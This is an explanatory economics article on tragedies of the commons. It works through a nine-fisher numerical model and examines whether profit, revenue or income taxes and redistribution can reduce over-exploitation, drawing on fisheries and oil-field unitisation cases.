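# Tragedies of the commons and whether redistribution can correct over-exploitation

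## What is a tragedy of the commons, and why does it happen?

A tragedy of the commons happens when many people share a resource and each gains by taking more, but together they take so much that all end up worse off than if they had held back. The standard examples are fishing grounds, pastures, forests and groundwater. Economists also apply the idea to crowded roads and to the atmosphere, where carbon emissions build up. The biologist Garrett Hardin named the problem in 1968, although economists had worked out its logic for fisheries more than a decade earlier.

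Tragedies of the commons affect what economists call common-pool resources. It is hard to keep people from using these resources, and whatever one user takes is lost to the others. A fish stock has both features, while a radio signal has only the first, because an extra listener leaves the signal intact for others. How badly a common-pool resource fares depends a good deal on the rules around it. The tragedy appears in its purest form under open access, where anyone may use the resource and no rule limits use.

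Over-use often leaves a few users rich and many poor, so one natural idea is to correct over-use by taxing the gains and sharing them out, or by persuading the winners to give them away. Whether that could work depends on why people take too much.

### From Lloyd's cattle to Hardin's herdsmen

In 1833 the Oxford economist William Forster Lloyd asked why the cattle on a common were "so puny and stunted" and the common so much barer than the enclosed fields beside it. The Land, a British magazine, reprints the passage in an article critical of Hardin. Lloyd's answer was that a farmer who adds a cow to his own field when it is already full gains nothing, because the cow eats grass the rest of his herd needs. On a common, the extra cow eats grass that would have fed everybody's cattle, so its owner bears only a small part of the loss.

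Lloyd used the pasture to illustrate a broader concern about population. *The Tragedy of ‘The Tragedy of the Commons’* (Karpoff, 2021) places him in the tradition of Thomas Malthus, who feared that population would outrun the food supply. The earliest clear statement of the problem that Karpoff could find is in a 1919 report on overfishing in Alaska by Gilbert and O'Malley, two biologists working for the US government. They described a salmon canner who would like to leave some fish to spawn. Whatever he spares, they wrote, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans." As a remedy, they suggested leasing or assigning the fishing grounds, so that the canners would hold something that would lose its value if the fish declined.

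The Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon gave the full economic analysis in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954). He argued that what people call depletion or overexploitation in fisheries is a sign that the sea yields no economic rent, which is the profit left after users have paid all the costs of extraction. A farmer who owns good land collects its rent, but nobody can collect the rent of a good fishing ground because nobody owns it. As long as boats there earn more than they cost to run, more boats come, until the average boat only just covers its costs and no rent is left. Gordon thought this explained why fishermen are poor beside some of the richest resources on earth. A year later, Anthony Scott, another Canadian economist, extended the argument and identified one solution, a single owner with the right to keep others off the water.

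Hardin's essay in *Science* is far better known than either, with more than 46,000 citations by Karpoff's count. Hardin describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from its sale, a gain of nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the loss from the overgrazing it causes, −1, so he bears only a small fraction of it. He therefore keeps adding animals, and so does everyone else. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," Hardin concluded. Like Lloyd, he was writing about population, and he argued that societies must give up the "freedom to breed", by coercion if necessary.

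Economists have criticised that passage harshly. Copeland and Taylor, in *Trade, tragedy, and the commons*, credit Gordon with the complete analysis and Hardin with popularising the term. Stavins (2010), in *The Problem of the Commons*, identifies a basic error in the herdsman's sum and cites Partha Dasgupta, who wrote in 1982 that it would be hard to find another passage as short and famous with as many errors. Hardin assumes that the herdsman's gain from an extra animal is always +1, however many are already grazing. But each additional animal has less grass to eat and costs money to keep, so at some point another one no longer pays for itself, even for an owner who cares nothing for his neighbours. Herds therefore do not grow "without limit". Ruin in Hardin's sense is a special case, and the normal result is a depleted resource, too much labour and equipment spent on it, and very little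 profit for anyone.

Karpoff argues that the accounts also differ on the cause. Hardin blamed free people multiplying in a finite world, while Gordon and Scott blamed the fact that nobody could exclude anybody else. The two diagnoses lead to different policies. In 1976 the United States claimed an exclusive zone reaching 200 miles from its coast, and supporters expected fish stocks to recover once the foreign fleets had left. Foreign boats had put pressure on the fish, but most of the fisheries stayed open to any American who wanted to fish, and overfishing continued.

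### Did real commons work like that?

Historians and political scientists object that Hardin's pasture is not a commons. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years*, find two confusions in the essay. Hardin treated the commons as a thing, the pasture, when the word properly refers to a way of governing a thing. He also described only open access, which is a different form of governance, and called it a commons. On a pasture held in common, a defined community owns the grazing rights, decides who may use the pasture and on what terms, and can turn outsiders away. Villages in medieval England ran pastures this way for a very long time, as did communities in many other parts of the world. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel Prize in 2009 largely for showing how such groups succeed and fail.

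The objection is right about the history and explains a confusion still found in much writing on the subject, but it weakens the logic less. Frischmann and colleagues quote Ostrom's observation that people who decide separately and anonymously, focusing on their immediate payoff, tend to overharvest, and that laboratory experiments have repeatedly produced this result. Hardin left out the fact that people can talk to each other. In the same experiments, letting participants meet face to face between rounds brought harvests close to the best level for the group.

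Karpoff, himself a critic of Hardin's essay, thinks other critics overemphasize the charge that Hardin believed the tragedy was inescapable, since Hardin wrote the essay to recommend remedies. The narrower claim, that users take too much when they cannot exclude newcomers and have no agreement among themselves, still holds. Working out how much they overuse the resource, and how much they lose as a result, requires numbers.

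### Nine fishers

Suppose nine fishers share a bay. Effort is the input a user puts into extraction, measured here in boat-days. Each boat-day brings in revenue of 140 minus the total number of boat-days for all nine fishers, so revenue per boat-day falls as total effort rises. Each boat-day costs 20 in fuel, gear and labour.

If total effort is E boat-days, each boat-day earns a profit of 140 − E − 20, or 120 − E, and the nine fishers together earn E × (120 − E). The efficient level of effort is the total at which the users' combined profit is highest, which here is 60 boat-days. Combined profit is then 3,600, or 400 for each fisher if they all work the same 6⅔ boat-days.

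However, a total of 60 boat-days is not stable. If eight fishers keep to 6⅔ boat-days each, the ninth maximizes his profit by fishing 33⅓. His profit rises from 400 to about 1,111, while each of the others' profits drops from 400 to about 222. He gains about 711, and the others together lose about 1,422, twice as much. Their losses are an external cost, a loss that one user's extraction causes to others and that the user does not bear. The other eight have the same incentive, so they will fish more too.

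Their expansion ends at a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, in which no user gains by changing only their own choice. Suppose a fisher already working e boat-days considers adding a little more. The extra effort earns a profit of 120 − E per boat-day, but it also lowers the revenue of every boat-day in the bay, including his own e, so his net gain is 120 − E − e. He stops adding effort when this reaches zero, which means e = 120 − E. With nine identical fishers, E is nine times e, so the only solution is 12 boat-days each and 108 in total. Revenue per boat-day has fallen to 32, the profit on each is 12, and every fisher earns 12 × 12 = 144. A fisher who alone switched to 11 or 13 boat-days would earn 143.

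When a fisher takes the last step up to equilibrium, from 11 boat-days to 12, his own profit rises by 1. The other eight fishers together lose 96, because each of their 96 boat-days now brings in 1 less. Economists have long proposed a charge equal to this external cost, which would stop him from adding the extra boat-day.

So far the number of fishers has stayed at nine, but under open access anyone can join. Outsiders see boats making 12 a day above cost and keep joining until total effort reaches 120 and revenue per boat-day falls to 20. Everyone then just covers their costs, which is Gordon's result.

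| | Total effort | Revenue per boat-day | Total revenue | Total cost | Joint profit | Profit per fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient level | 60 | 80 | 4,800 | 1,200 | 3,600 | 400 |
| Equilibrium of nine | 108 | 32 | 3,456 | 2,160 | 1,296 | 144 |
| Open access | 120 | 20 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | 0 |

The three rows fit a general formula in which N identical fishers reach an equilibrium effort of 120 × N/(N + 1). *Generic catastrophic poverty when selfish investors exploit a degradable common resource* (Gros, 2022) derives a more general version for any resource whose productivity falls linearly. A single fisher chooses 60, the efficient level, because he bears all the damage. Two fishers exert a total effort of 80, which supports Karpoff's point that a commons problem does not require many users, though they lose only about a ninth of the possible profit. Nine fishers lose almost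 two thirds of it. As N grows, total effort approaches 120.

### Why this is not quite a prisoner's dilemma

Textbooks often present the tragedy of the commons as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each player can either cooperate or defect. A player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, yet everyone would prefer universal cooperation to universal defection.

If the nine fishers can each choose only 6⅔ or 12 boat-days, they face a true prisoner's dilemma. When the other eight choose 6⅔, a fisher earns 400 by doing the same and 656 by taking 12. When the others all take 12, he earns about 116 by choosing 6⅔ and 144 by taking 12. Taking 12 also earns him more when some of the others choose 6⅔ and the rest take 12.

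Real fishers can choose any number of boat-days, and each fisher's best choice then depends on what the others do. To find it, subtract the others' total from 120 and halve the result. A fisher alone in the bay does best with 60 boat-days. If the others put in 96, he does best with 12, and if they put in 120, he does best to stay in port. Gros shows that, well beyond the straight-line case, a user's best investment depends on the total because the total determines what one more unit will earn.

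One fisher's restraint therefore does little to reduce total fishing. Suppose one of the nine gives up fishing out of concern for the stock. In the two-choice game, this would not change what the others do. Here, the remaining eight find the fishing better and expand from 12 boat-days to 13⅓ each, so total effort falls only from 108 boat-days to about 107. Even with no newcomers, the others replace nearly all of the 12 boat-days he gave up. With open entry, all 12 would be replaced.

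In the continuous problem, over-use is a matter of degree rather than an all-or-nothing choice between cooperation and defection, so a partial remedy can help. Cutting total effort from 108 to 90 would still leave the bay badly overfished by the standard of 60, but it would more than double joint profit, from 1,296 to 2,700.

### The fish behind the curve

The line "140 minus total effort" has exactly the shape that a standard model of a growing fish population produces. Stavins presents the version that comes from Gordon and the biologist M. B. Schaefer.

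A fish stock grows slowly when it is small, because there are few fish to breed, and when it is very large, because food runs short. The logistic equation describes this pattern. If S is the size of the stock and K is the largest stock the water can support, yearly growth is δ × S × (1 − S/K), where δ is the rate at which a small, uncrowded population multiplies. Growth is zero when there are no fish or when the stock is at K, and it is fastest when the stock is half of K.

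If each boat-day lands a fixed fraction α of the stock, the total catch is α × S × E. That catch can be sustained only if it equals the stock's growth. Setting the two equal and solving for the stock gives S = K × (1 − αE/δ), so the stock falls linearly as sustained effort rises. Catch per boat-day is proportional to the stock, so at a constant fish price, revenue per boat-day also falls linearly with effort. With suitable values for the price and the biological constants, it equals 140 − E.

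Under this reading of the nine-fisher example, the stock as a share of its unfished size is 1 − E/140, where E is effort in boat-days. At the efficient level of 60 boat-days, 57 per cent of the fish remain, compared with about 23 per cent at the nine-fisher equilibrium of 108 and about 14 per cent under open access. The sustained catch is largest at 70 boat-days, where the stock is half its unfished size, and shrinks as effort rises further. At equilibrium, the nine fishers work 80 per cent more than they would at the efficient level but land 28 per cent less fish.

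Managers often aim for the maximum sustainable yield, the biggest catch that can last. In the example, this takes 70 boat-days and gives a joint profit of 3,500, compared with 3,600 at 60 boat-days. The last ten boat-days bring in more fish, but the extra fish are worth less than the cost of catching them. As Stavins explains, the biggest sustainable catch would be efficient only if fishing cost nothing.

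These figures depend on simplifying assumptions. Stavins compares steady states and ignores discounting, which values future income less than present income. A fishery that discounted would choose a level of effort somewhat above 60. The equilibrium of 108 also assumes that fishers foresee how their own effort will reduce the stock over time. If each fisher instead took the current stock as given, he would send out another boat whenever the catch was worth more than the cost of the trip, and even nine fishers would end up at 120.

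Cheaper fishing also brings the bay closer to Hardin's ruin. At a cost of 20, open access leaves a seventh of the stock alive, because the remaining fish would cost more to catch than they are worth. If better boats and sonar brought the cost down towards zero, open-access effort would rise towards 140 and the stock would disappear. Gros similarly concludes from his own model that cheaper technology leads to heavier exploitation.

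Under the logistic equation, a depleted stock always recovers once fishing stops. But some populations have a minimum viable size below which deaths exceed births, for instance because animals scattered over a huge range can no longer find mates. Biologists call this critical depensation. If hunting stops while the population is above that size, it grows back towards K, but if it is already below, it declines to extinction. Hunters could therefore wipe out the passenger pigeon without shooting every bird. International agreements have banned the hunting of blue whales since 1965, and when Stavins wrote it was still unclear whether they had recovered, although numbers were rising in one region.

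### How large the problem is

Stavins collects several studies of fisheries that found gaps between actual and efficient levels of fishing as wide as those in the example. One estimated that nine ships would have been efficient in the Bering Sea halibut fishery, which had 140. New England lobstermen in 1966 had nearly a million traps in the water when about 450,000 would have been efficient. In two lobster fisheries in eastern Canada, effort exceeded the efficient level by some 350 per cent, and the waste came to about a quarter of the market value of the catch. These estimates are old, and each depends on a model of what the efficient fleet would have been. The halibut boats were also working under various restrictions, which had plainly not stopped the fleet from growing.

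The usual global measure of overfishing is the share of fish stocks that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) classes as overfished. That share is 37.6 per cent in the FAO's June 2026 report on world fisheries, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). The share not overfished fell to 62.4 per cent, from 64.5 per cent in the previous report two years earlier. The FAO used a new method that covers more stocks (Marine Stewardship Council, MSC 2026), which may explain part of the fall. Large stocks also tend to be in better shape than small ones. By weight, 72.6 per cent of the landings that the FAO assessed for 2023 came from sustainably fished stocks. Manuel Barange of the FAO told Mongabay that the biggest problem is insufficient management, ahead of illegal fishing.

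The FAO's test is biological, so it probably understates the economic loss. A stock can be large enough to pass even when far too many boats compete for it and their costs use up the rent, the profit the fishery could have earned.

### Who ends up with what

Nine identical fishers share their losses equally, but real users differ. One may have a faster boat, another may live closer to the fishing grounds, and a third may have borrowed at a lower rate. Gros, a physicist at Goethe University Frankfurt, worked out how much each user earns when users differ in these ways and anyone may exploit the resource.

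In his model, each user decides how much to invest in the resource, and the return on each unit invested falls as total investment rises. Users differ only in their cost per unit. Those whose cost is above the equilibrium return invest nothing. For the rest, profit is proportional to the square of the gap between the return and their cost, because a user with a lower cost earns more on each unit and also invests more units. In the nine-fisher example, the equilibrium return is 32, and a fisher with cost c works 32 − c boat-days and earns a profit of (32 − c)².

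Gros's main result is that as the number of users grows, a typical user's profit shrinks with the square of that number. Twice as many users get about a quarter as much each, rather than the half one would expect. Newcomers reduce both the margin on each unit and the number of units each person has room for. Nineteen fishers in the bay would earn 36 each, where nine earned 144. If the nineteen agreed to stay at 60 boat-days in total, they would earn 189 each. Gros calls this squared decline "catastrophic poverty" and stresses that it can happen without the resource being ruined, as long as users keep investing until almost no margin is left.

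A few users can escape the tragedy. Gros calls users oligarchs if their costs are so far below everyone else's that their profits stay large however many others join. In one of his simulations, 18 users with similar costs earn a total of 0.040 in the model's units, compared with the 0.231 they would have earned by cooperating. Gros then adds a user whose cost is a third below the lowest of the 18. The newcomer drives out three of the original users and earns 0.035. The remaining 15 earn less than 0.027 in total, so the newcomer earns roughly twenty times as much as their average.

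These results come from a model, with no data behind them, and Gros notes their limits. They hold when each extra unit costs a user the same as the last one, more, or slightly less. With strong economies of scale, established users are protected from small newcomers, mass poverty in his sense does not occur, and a weak user who is still making a small profit can be forced out with little warning. The users in the model also never talk to each other or make rules.

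Within those limits, one of his findings bears directly on redistribution. Total investment depends only on the number of users and their average cost, not on how costs are spread among them. The same is true in the bay. If one fisher has a cost of 4 and the other eight have a cost of 22, the average is still 20. The low-cost fisher now works 28 boat-days and earns 784, while the others each work 10 and earn 100, or 800 in total. Incomes have become very unequal, yet total effort is still 108 boat-days and the stock is still at 23 per cent of its natural size.

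## What changes when profits are taxed and shared out afterwards?

Suppose the nine fishers have put in their 108 boat-days and the village then decides to share the profit of 1,296 more fairly. It can split the money into nine equal parts, give it all to the poorest fisher or spend it on a school. But the bay could have yielded a profit of 3,600, and no transfer will recover the missing 2,304. Of that, the fishers spent 960 on fuel, gear and labour for the 48 boat-days beyond the efficient level. The other 1,344 is the value of the fish that the depleted stock did not produce.

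Sharing out profits afterwards can still make incomes more equal, which is usually the purpose. In the version of the bay where one low-cost fisher earned 784 and the other eight earned 100 each, equal shares would give everyone 176. Eight of the nine would be much better off, but the stock would still be at 23 per cent of its unfished size.

A tax that the fishers know about in advance might also change how much they fish, depending on what is taxed and who gets the money.

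### A tax on profit, spent elsewhere

Suppose the government takes half of every fisher's profit and spends it outside the bay. A fisher who works e boat-days, when total effort is E, now keeps half of e × (120 − E). The choice of e that maximises his profit also maximises half of it, so he still works 12 boat-days. The tax doesn't change his best choice at any rate t below 100 per cent, because he keeps the same fraction of his profit, 1 − t, however much he fishes. Total effort stays at 108, and at a rate of 50 per cent each fisher takes home 72 instead of 144. At exactly 100 per cent he keeps nothing whatever he does, and the model no longer predicts how much he will fish.

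A progressive tax does not reduce over-fishing either. As long as a fisher keeps some part of each extra unit of profit, more profit before tax means more after tax, so his best choice is the same as without the tax. Under open access the tax raises no money, because there is no profit to tax.

Economists usually count this neutrality as a merit because it lets a government collect resource rent without distorting anyone's decisions. In an overfished bay, though, those decisions need to change. The neutrality depends on taxing true profit, with every cost deducted, including the value of the fisher's own time. Ordinary income taxes do not deduct all of these costs, so they need separate treatment.

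### Returning the tax in equal shares

Now suppose the government returns the money to the nine fishers in equal parts. Each fisher still pays tax on his own profit, but he also receives a ninth of everything collected, so he has a stake in how well the others do. With N fishers his income is

(1 − t) × e × (120 − E) + (t/N) × E × (120 − E).

The first term is what he keeps of his own profit and the second is his share of the pool. If he fishes slightly more, his own profit changes at a rate of 120 − E − e per boat-day, and the group's joint profit changes at a rate of 120 − 2E. He stops adding effort when the two effects, weighted by his stake in each, cancel out:

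(1 − t) × (120 − E − e) + (t/N) × (120 − 2E) = 0.

Identical fishers all choose the same effort, so e is E/N. Solving for E gives

E = 120 × m/(m + 1), where m = N − (N − 1) × t.

Without a tax, the total effort of N fishers is 120 × N/(N + 1). This has the same form as the formula with the tax, so taxing profits and sharing the revenue equally changes total effort as much as reducing the number of fishers from N to m. With a 50 per cent tax, nine fishers exert the same total effort as five untaxed fishers.

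| Tax rate | Acts like this many untaxed fishers | Total effort | Joint profit | Income per fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 108 | 1,296 | 144 |
| 25% | 7 | 105 | 1,575 | 175 |
| 50% | 5 | 100 | 2,000 | 222 |
| 75% | 3 | 90 | 2,700 | 300 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 77 | 3,306 | 367 |
| 100% | 1 | 60 | 3,600 | 400 |

Most of the reduction in effort comes at very high tax rates. The first 50 percentage points remove 8 boat-days and the last 25 remove 30. At the 50 per cent rate, a fisher keeps half of his own profit and gets back a ninth of the half he paid in, so he ends up with ten eighteenths of his own profit and one eighteenth of everyone else's. He therefore gives his neighbours' losses a tenth of the weight he gives his own. When total effort is 100, a little more fishing earns him 8.9 per boat-day and costs the other eight 88.9 between them. He counts only a tenth of their loss, which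 is also 8.9, so he has no reason to fish less.

A partial tax still helps in this bay. With nine fishers, joint profit rises by more than half at a rate of 50 per cent and more than doubles at 75 per cent. The benefit depends on the group being small. With 1,000 fishers, a 50 per cent tax lowers total effort from 119.88 to 119.76 boat-days. Joint profit doubles, but only from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent of the most the bay could yield. A 75 per cent tax brings nine fishers down to 90 boat-days in total, whereas 1,000 fishers would need a rate of 99.8 per cent to reach that level.

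The effect also depends on who shares the money. If the nine fishers live in a town of 900 people and the tax is split among all 900, each fisher gets back only 1/900 of the pool. At a tax rate of 50 per cent, total effort is 107.9, almost the same as without the tax. Spreading the money widely may be fairer to the townspeople, but it removes nearly all of the fishers' reason to fish less.

### A tax on revenue

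A tax on gross revenue works differently because fishers cannot deduct their costs. At a rate t, a fisher keeps a share 1 − t of his revenue but still pays 20 for each boat-day. His best choice is the same as if there were no tax and a boat-day cost 20/(1 − t). A 50 per cent tax therefore has the same effect on his choice as doubling the cost of a boat-day to 40.

With nine fishers and a tax rate of t, total effort is 0.9 × (140 − 20/(1 − t)) boat-days. It falls to 102 at a rate of 25 per cent and to 90 at 50 per cent, even if the government spends all the money elsewhere. Effort reaches the efficient level of 60 at a rate of 8/11, or about 73 per cent. Higher rates reduce it too much. At 75 per cent the fishers work only 54 boat-days, and above 86 per cent they stop fishing.

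The bay is now fished efficiently, but the fishers are poorer. Their catch sells for 4,800, of which the government takes about 3,491. After paying 1,200 in costs, they have 109 left, or about 12 each, compared with 144 each when they overfished. They would gain from the tax only if the government returned most of the money to them, and it would have to do so in a way that did not reward fishing.

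The right rate also depends on the cost of fishing, and the tax is much weaker when fishing is cheap. If better equipment cut the cost of a boat-day from 20 to 2, a tax of 8/11 would leave effort at 119, well above the efficient level of 69. Bringing effort down to that level would take a rate of about 97 per cent. If fishing cost nothing, revenue and profit would be the same, and the tax would have no effect on effort.

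### How much would a fisher have to care about the others?

In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, the computer scientists Apt and Schäfer (2011) ask how much weight players would have to put on the whole group's welfare before the best outcome became an equilibrium. They add α times the group's total profit to each player's own profit, and define a game's "selfishness level" as the smallest α that works. It is 1 in one standard version of the prisoner's dilemma, but they prove that it is infinite for the tragedy of the commons.

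They prove the same for a model of competing firms with the same equations as the nine-fisher example, so the bay illustrates the proof. If each fisher is working the efficient 6⅔ boat-days and one adds a single boat-day, he gains about 52 and joint profit falls by 1, so an α of 52 or more would stop him. If he adds a tenth of a boat-day, he gains about 5.3 and joint profit falls by 0.01, so α would have to be about 532. For a hundredth of a boat-day, it would have to be about 5,332. However large α is, he would still benefit from a small enough increase.

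This happens because joint profit barely changes near its maximum. At the efficient level of effort, a fisher's gain from a tiny increase in effort equals the others' loss. A fisher who gives the others' losses even slightly less weight than his own gains will therefore fish a little more than is efficient.

Taxing profits and sharing the revenue equally leads to the same algebra as concern for others. A fisher who keeps 1 − t of his own profit and receives t/N of the total makes the same choices as one who values his own profit plus α times the total, where α = t/(N × (1 − t)). Solving for t gives t = αN/(1 + αN), which is how Apt and Schäfer convert between the two ways of describing concern for others. Every finite α corresponds to a tax rate below 100 per cent, and an infinite α corresponds to full sharing.

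An infinite selfishness level means that no finite α lets the players reach the exact optimum, but coming close is much easier. If each fisher valued the group's total profit as much as his own, α would be 1, equivalent to a 90 per cent tax shared among the nine. Total effort would be 77 boat-days and joint profit would be 92 per cent of the maximum. The theorem also relies on fishers being able to exceed their share by any amount, however small. If they could choose only between 6⅔ and 12 boat-days, an α of 9 would be enough to reach the optimum, though that still corresponds to a tax of almost 99 per cent.

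Full sharing also works far beyond fisheries. *Achieving an Efficient and Fair Equilibrium Through Taxation* (Gao and Huang, 2017) studies a tax whose proceeds go only to the other players. With N players, a flat rate of (N − 1)/N makes the best outcome an equilibrium in any game where players choose once, at the same time, and all know the rules and everyone's payoffs. No other rate does so in every such game. For nine fishers the rate is 8/9, which is equivalent to the 100 per cent scheme because each fisher again ends up with a ninth of the total profit.

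Gao also separates efficiency from fairness. Giving some players larger tax allowances changes how much each receives but not what anyone should do, because the allowances are fixed in advance. A village could therefore use the tax rate to protect the stock and the allowances to help its poorer fishers.

### Games where a small tax is enough

Much lower rates work when selfish behaviour harms others far more than it benefits the person responsible. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, calculate the largest share of their own rewards that players can keep and still do better by cooperating. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects gains 1 and reduces the other player's reward by 3. If each player promises the other slightly more than a quarter of their own rewards, both do better by cooperating.

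With three players, where each one's cooperation benefits both of the others equally, the share they can keep falls from three quarters to three fifths. It returns to three quarters if each player's choice affects only one other person and each player gives a stake in his earnings to the person whose behaviour affects him. This is of little help in the bay, because everyone who draws on the same fish stock affects everyone else. Willis and colleagues show that keeping 1/N, where N is the number of players, is always low enough in the games they study. The nine fishers need to go that low, keeping a ninth of their profits and giving away the rest.

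In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), the group later tested reward sharing on computer programs that learn by trial and error. In one simulation, the programs pick apples that grow back more slowly as a patch empties, and a patch picked bare never recovers. Groups of two to four learned to leave enough apples, while groups of five to seven stripped the patches. Across this and two other simulations, the researchers found that sharing rewards can lead selfish learners to act in ways that benefit the group. The programs had to commit in advance to sharing a fixed proportion of their rewards, so the results don't show how unexpected redistribution would affect behaviour.

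Tax rates can fall further if the government shares out the money according to how the players behaved. *Instability and Efficiency of Non-cooperative Games* (Zhang, 2024) gives an example with two players who each earn 100 if both cooperate. A player who defects alone earns 102 and leaves the other with nothing. Without intervention, the players earn 3 and 1 in the best equilibrium. In the example, the government taxes all incomes at just under 2 per cent. It refunds the tax if both players cooperate, and if one defects, it gives that player's tax to the other. The defector then keeps 100, no more than he would have earned by cooperating, so mutual cooperation, the best outcome, becomes an equilibrium.

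The low rate is due more to the game's payoffs than to the design of the refund. Defecting gains a player only 2 and reduces the other player's payoff by 100, so even equal sharing would work at about 4 per cent. The fishers are far more tempted to defect, because one who exceeds the efficient level can raise his profit from 400 to 1,111. If the government refunded the tax when everyone held back and withheld the refund from anyone who did not, the rate would have to reach 64 per cent before his best deviation stopped being profitable. That is below the 100 per cent that equal sharing needs, and each fisher would get the whole tax back in a season when everyone complied.

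To set this up, the government would have to know the efficient level of fishing and what each fisher should earn there. It would also have to identify anyone who deviated from that level. A fisher who went from 6⅔ to 33⅓ boat-days would be easy to spot because he would earn five times as much as anyone else. One who went to 7 boat-days would earn 418 while the others earned 398, and a good week or a better buyer could also explain that gap.

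Zhang points out that tax authorities usually see what people earn, not what they do. In one of his examples, where fines are small, rules based on income can reach only 52 per cent of the best total, while rules based on actions can reach 99 per cent.

Zhang judges each scheme by its best equilibrium, assuming that people will follow an official recommendation if they expect others to. But if the government gave refunds only when all nine incomes were on target, overfishing would also remain an equilibrium. With the other eight at 12 boat-days, no fisher could trigger a refund by cutting back alone, so everyone would stay at 12 and keep 52 after tax. Refunding each fisher according to his own effort would avoid this problem, but the scheme would then pay fishers for restraint, and someone would have to count their boat-days.

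### Full sharing in practice

Oil companies have used full profit sharing for decades. An oil reservoir often lies under land with many owners, and the traditional American rule gives the oil to whoever brings it to the surface. Each company therefore drills too many wells and pumps too fast, drawing oil from under its neighbours and lowering the underground pressure that pushes the oil up.

The remedy is unitisation, in which the companies run the reservoir as a single operation. According to the Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission, each owner then receives a fixed share of the revenue from every well in the field, instead of the revenue from their own wells. One company usually does all the drilling and pumping. Total output can be two to five times what competing companies would have recovered.

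The companies' shares of the profit can differ, as long as each company bears the same percentage of the costs as it receives of the output. A company with 30 per cent of a field's profit then wants that profit to be as large as possible, and so does a company with 5 per cent. Of 60 unit contracts from the United States and Canada, 47 met this condition. They included all 27 contracts that treated the reservoir as a single whole, but only one of the 11 that divided it into an oil zone and a gas zone.

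Companies that share a field can disagree about how to run it when their shares of the oil and gas do not match, as happened at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska. After eight years of bargaining, BP had 51 per cent of the oil zone but only 14 per cent of the gas zone, while Exxon and ARCO each had 22 per cent of the oil and 42 per cent of the gas. BP wanted to pump gas back underground to force out more oil. Exxon and ARCO preferred to extract liquids from the gas and sell them. In 1995 ARCO increased its shipments of these liquids, and BP cut its own to cancel out the increase. BP also sought permission to build a pipeline that the field did not need, to keep its oil separate. BP estimated that ARCO's plan would have reduced the field's output by 60 to 80 million barrels.

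Libecap and Smith (2001), in *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool*, argue that it may be impossible to run a field with both oil and gas as a single unit on terms that every owner prefers to operating separately. Even for simpler fields, negotiations can take years. In 1975, reservoir-wide units accounted for only 38 per cent of Oklahoma's oil production and 20 per cent of Texas's.

The nine fishers would have similar trouble forming a voluntary pool. Suppose eight of them agree to share all their profits and fish as one business while the ninth stays out. The bay then effectively has two competitors, each working 40 boat-days and earning 1,600. The outsider keeps his whole profit, while the eight members get 200 each. That is better than the 144 they earned before, but every member would rather be the outsider. If only seven joined, they would earn 129 each, less than they would earn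 without a pool.

Some American states therefore let regulators compel unitisation once a large majority of the affected owners agree (*Oil and the Law of Capture*, *Resources* magazine). But Smith and Libecap (2001) argue in *The Economic Evolution of Petroleum Property Rights in the United States* that in some circumstances forcing owners into a unit may not leave them better off overall.

A salmon fishery at Chignik in Alaska dealt with outsiders in another way. Some permit holders formed a voluntary cooperative that shared its profits, and regulators divided the permitted catch between the cooperative and independent fishers, so the independents could not simply catch the fish that the cooperative spared. Deacon, Parker and Costello, in *Improving Efficiency by Assigning Harvest Rights to Fishery Cooperatives*, compared the two groups over the 2002 to 2004 seasons. The cooperative left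 most of the fishing to its most efficient members, while those who stayed ashore still received a share of the profits. It also caught its fish closer to port.

*Reforming Fisheries* (Deacon, Parker and Costello, 2013) estimates that the arrangement raised the fishery's rent by at least 33 per cent. Sharing was only part of the reason, because the regulators had already limited the total catch and the cooperative decided centrally who would fish and where, just as the operator of an oil unit decides where to drill. Neither case therefore shows what would happen if people pooled all their profits but each still decided alone how much to take.

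Some of the independents were worse off after the cooperative formed, and two of them sued. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the arrangement broke a state law requiring permit holders to operate their own boats, and the cooperative ended in 2006.

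## Can an income tax discourage over-exploitation?

A tax office usually knows how much a person earned in a year, but not how much of it came from fish that others would otherwise have caught. An ordinary income tax therefore applies to fishing and all other work at the same rate. Its effect on the fish stock depends on what people would do if they fished less.

Suppose for simplicity that the whole cost of a boat-day, 20, is the value of the fisher's own time. If he would otherwise rest, the income tax takes part of his fishing revenue but does not reduce the value of his rest. It then works like the tax on revenue, which cut total effort to 90 boat-days at a rate of 50 per cent. If he would otherwise work ashore for 20 a day, the tax cuts his wage and his fishing revenue in the same proportion. Fishing stays as attractive relative to shore work, so total effort stays at 108 boat-days,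 as it does under a tax on true profit.

The tax may still lead him to work less. Suppose each fisher works 30 days without a tax, 12 at sea and 18 ashore, and he cuts this to 24 because of an income tax. He gives up six days of shore work and keeps fishing for 12, because extra fishing adds more to his income than the 20 a day he earns ashore until he reaches 12 boat-days, when it adds the same. The bay is as overfished as before, and the nine fishers together have lost 1,080 in wages in exchange for rest that they value at less than that.

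### The argument for high top rates

In 1975 the American economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket. Some of the money is lost on the way because taxes and transfers weaken people's reasons to work and save. Okun was willing to accept some leakage for the sake of equality, but he thought societies had to trade equality against efficiency.

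The trade-off is milder if some top incomes come at other people's expense. Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva (2014), in *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes*, distinguish three ways top earners may respond to a higher tax rate: working less, hiding or relabeling income, and bargaining less hard for pay. If shareholders would have paid for an executive's raise, society loses nothing when the executive stops pushing for it.

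Leaving tax avoidance aside, their formula for the best top rate is

(1 + a × b)/(1 + a × r).

Here r is the percentage by which top incomes rise when top earners keep 1 per cent more of each extra dollar, and b is the part of r that comes from bargaining. The number a describes how incomes are spread at the top and is about 1.5 in the United States. With r at 0.5 and no bargaining, the best top rate is 57 per cent. If bargaining accounts for 0.3 of the 0.5, the best rate rises to 83 per cent. Both rates are calculated with no weight on the top earners' own losses.

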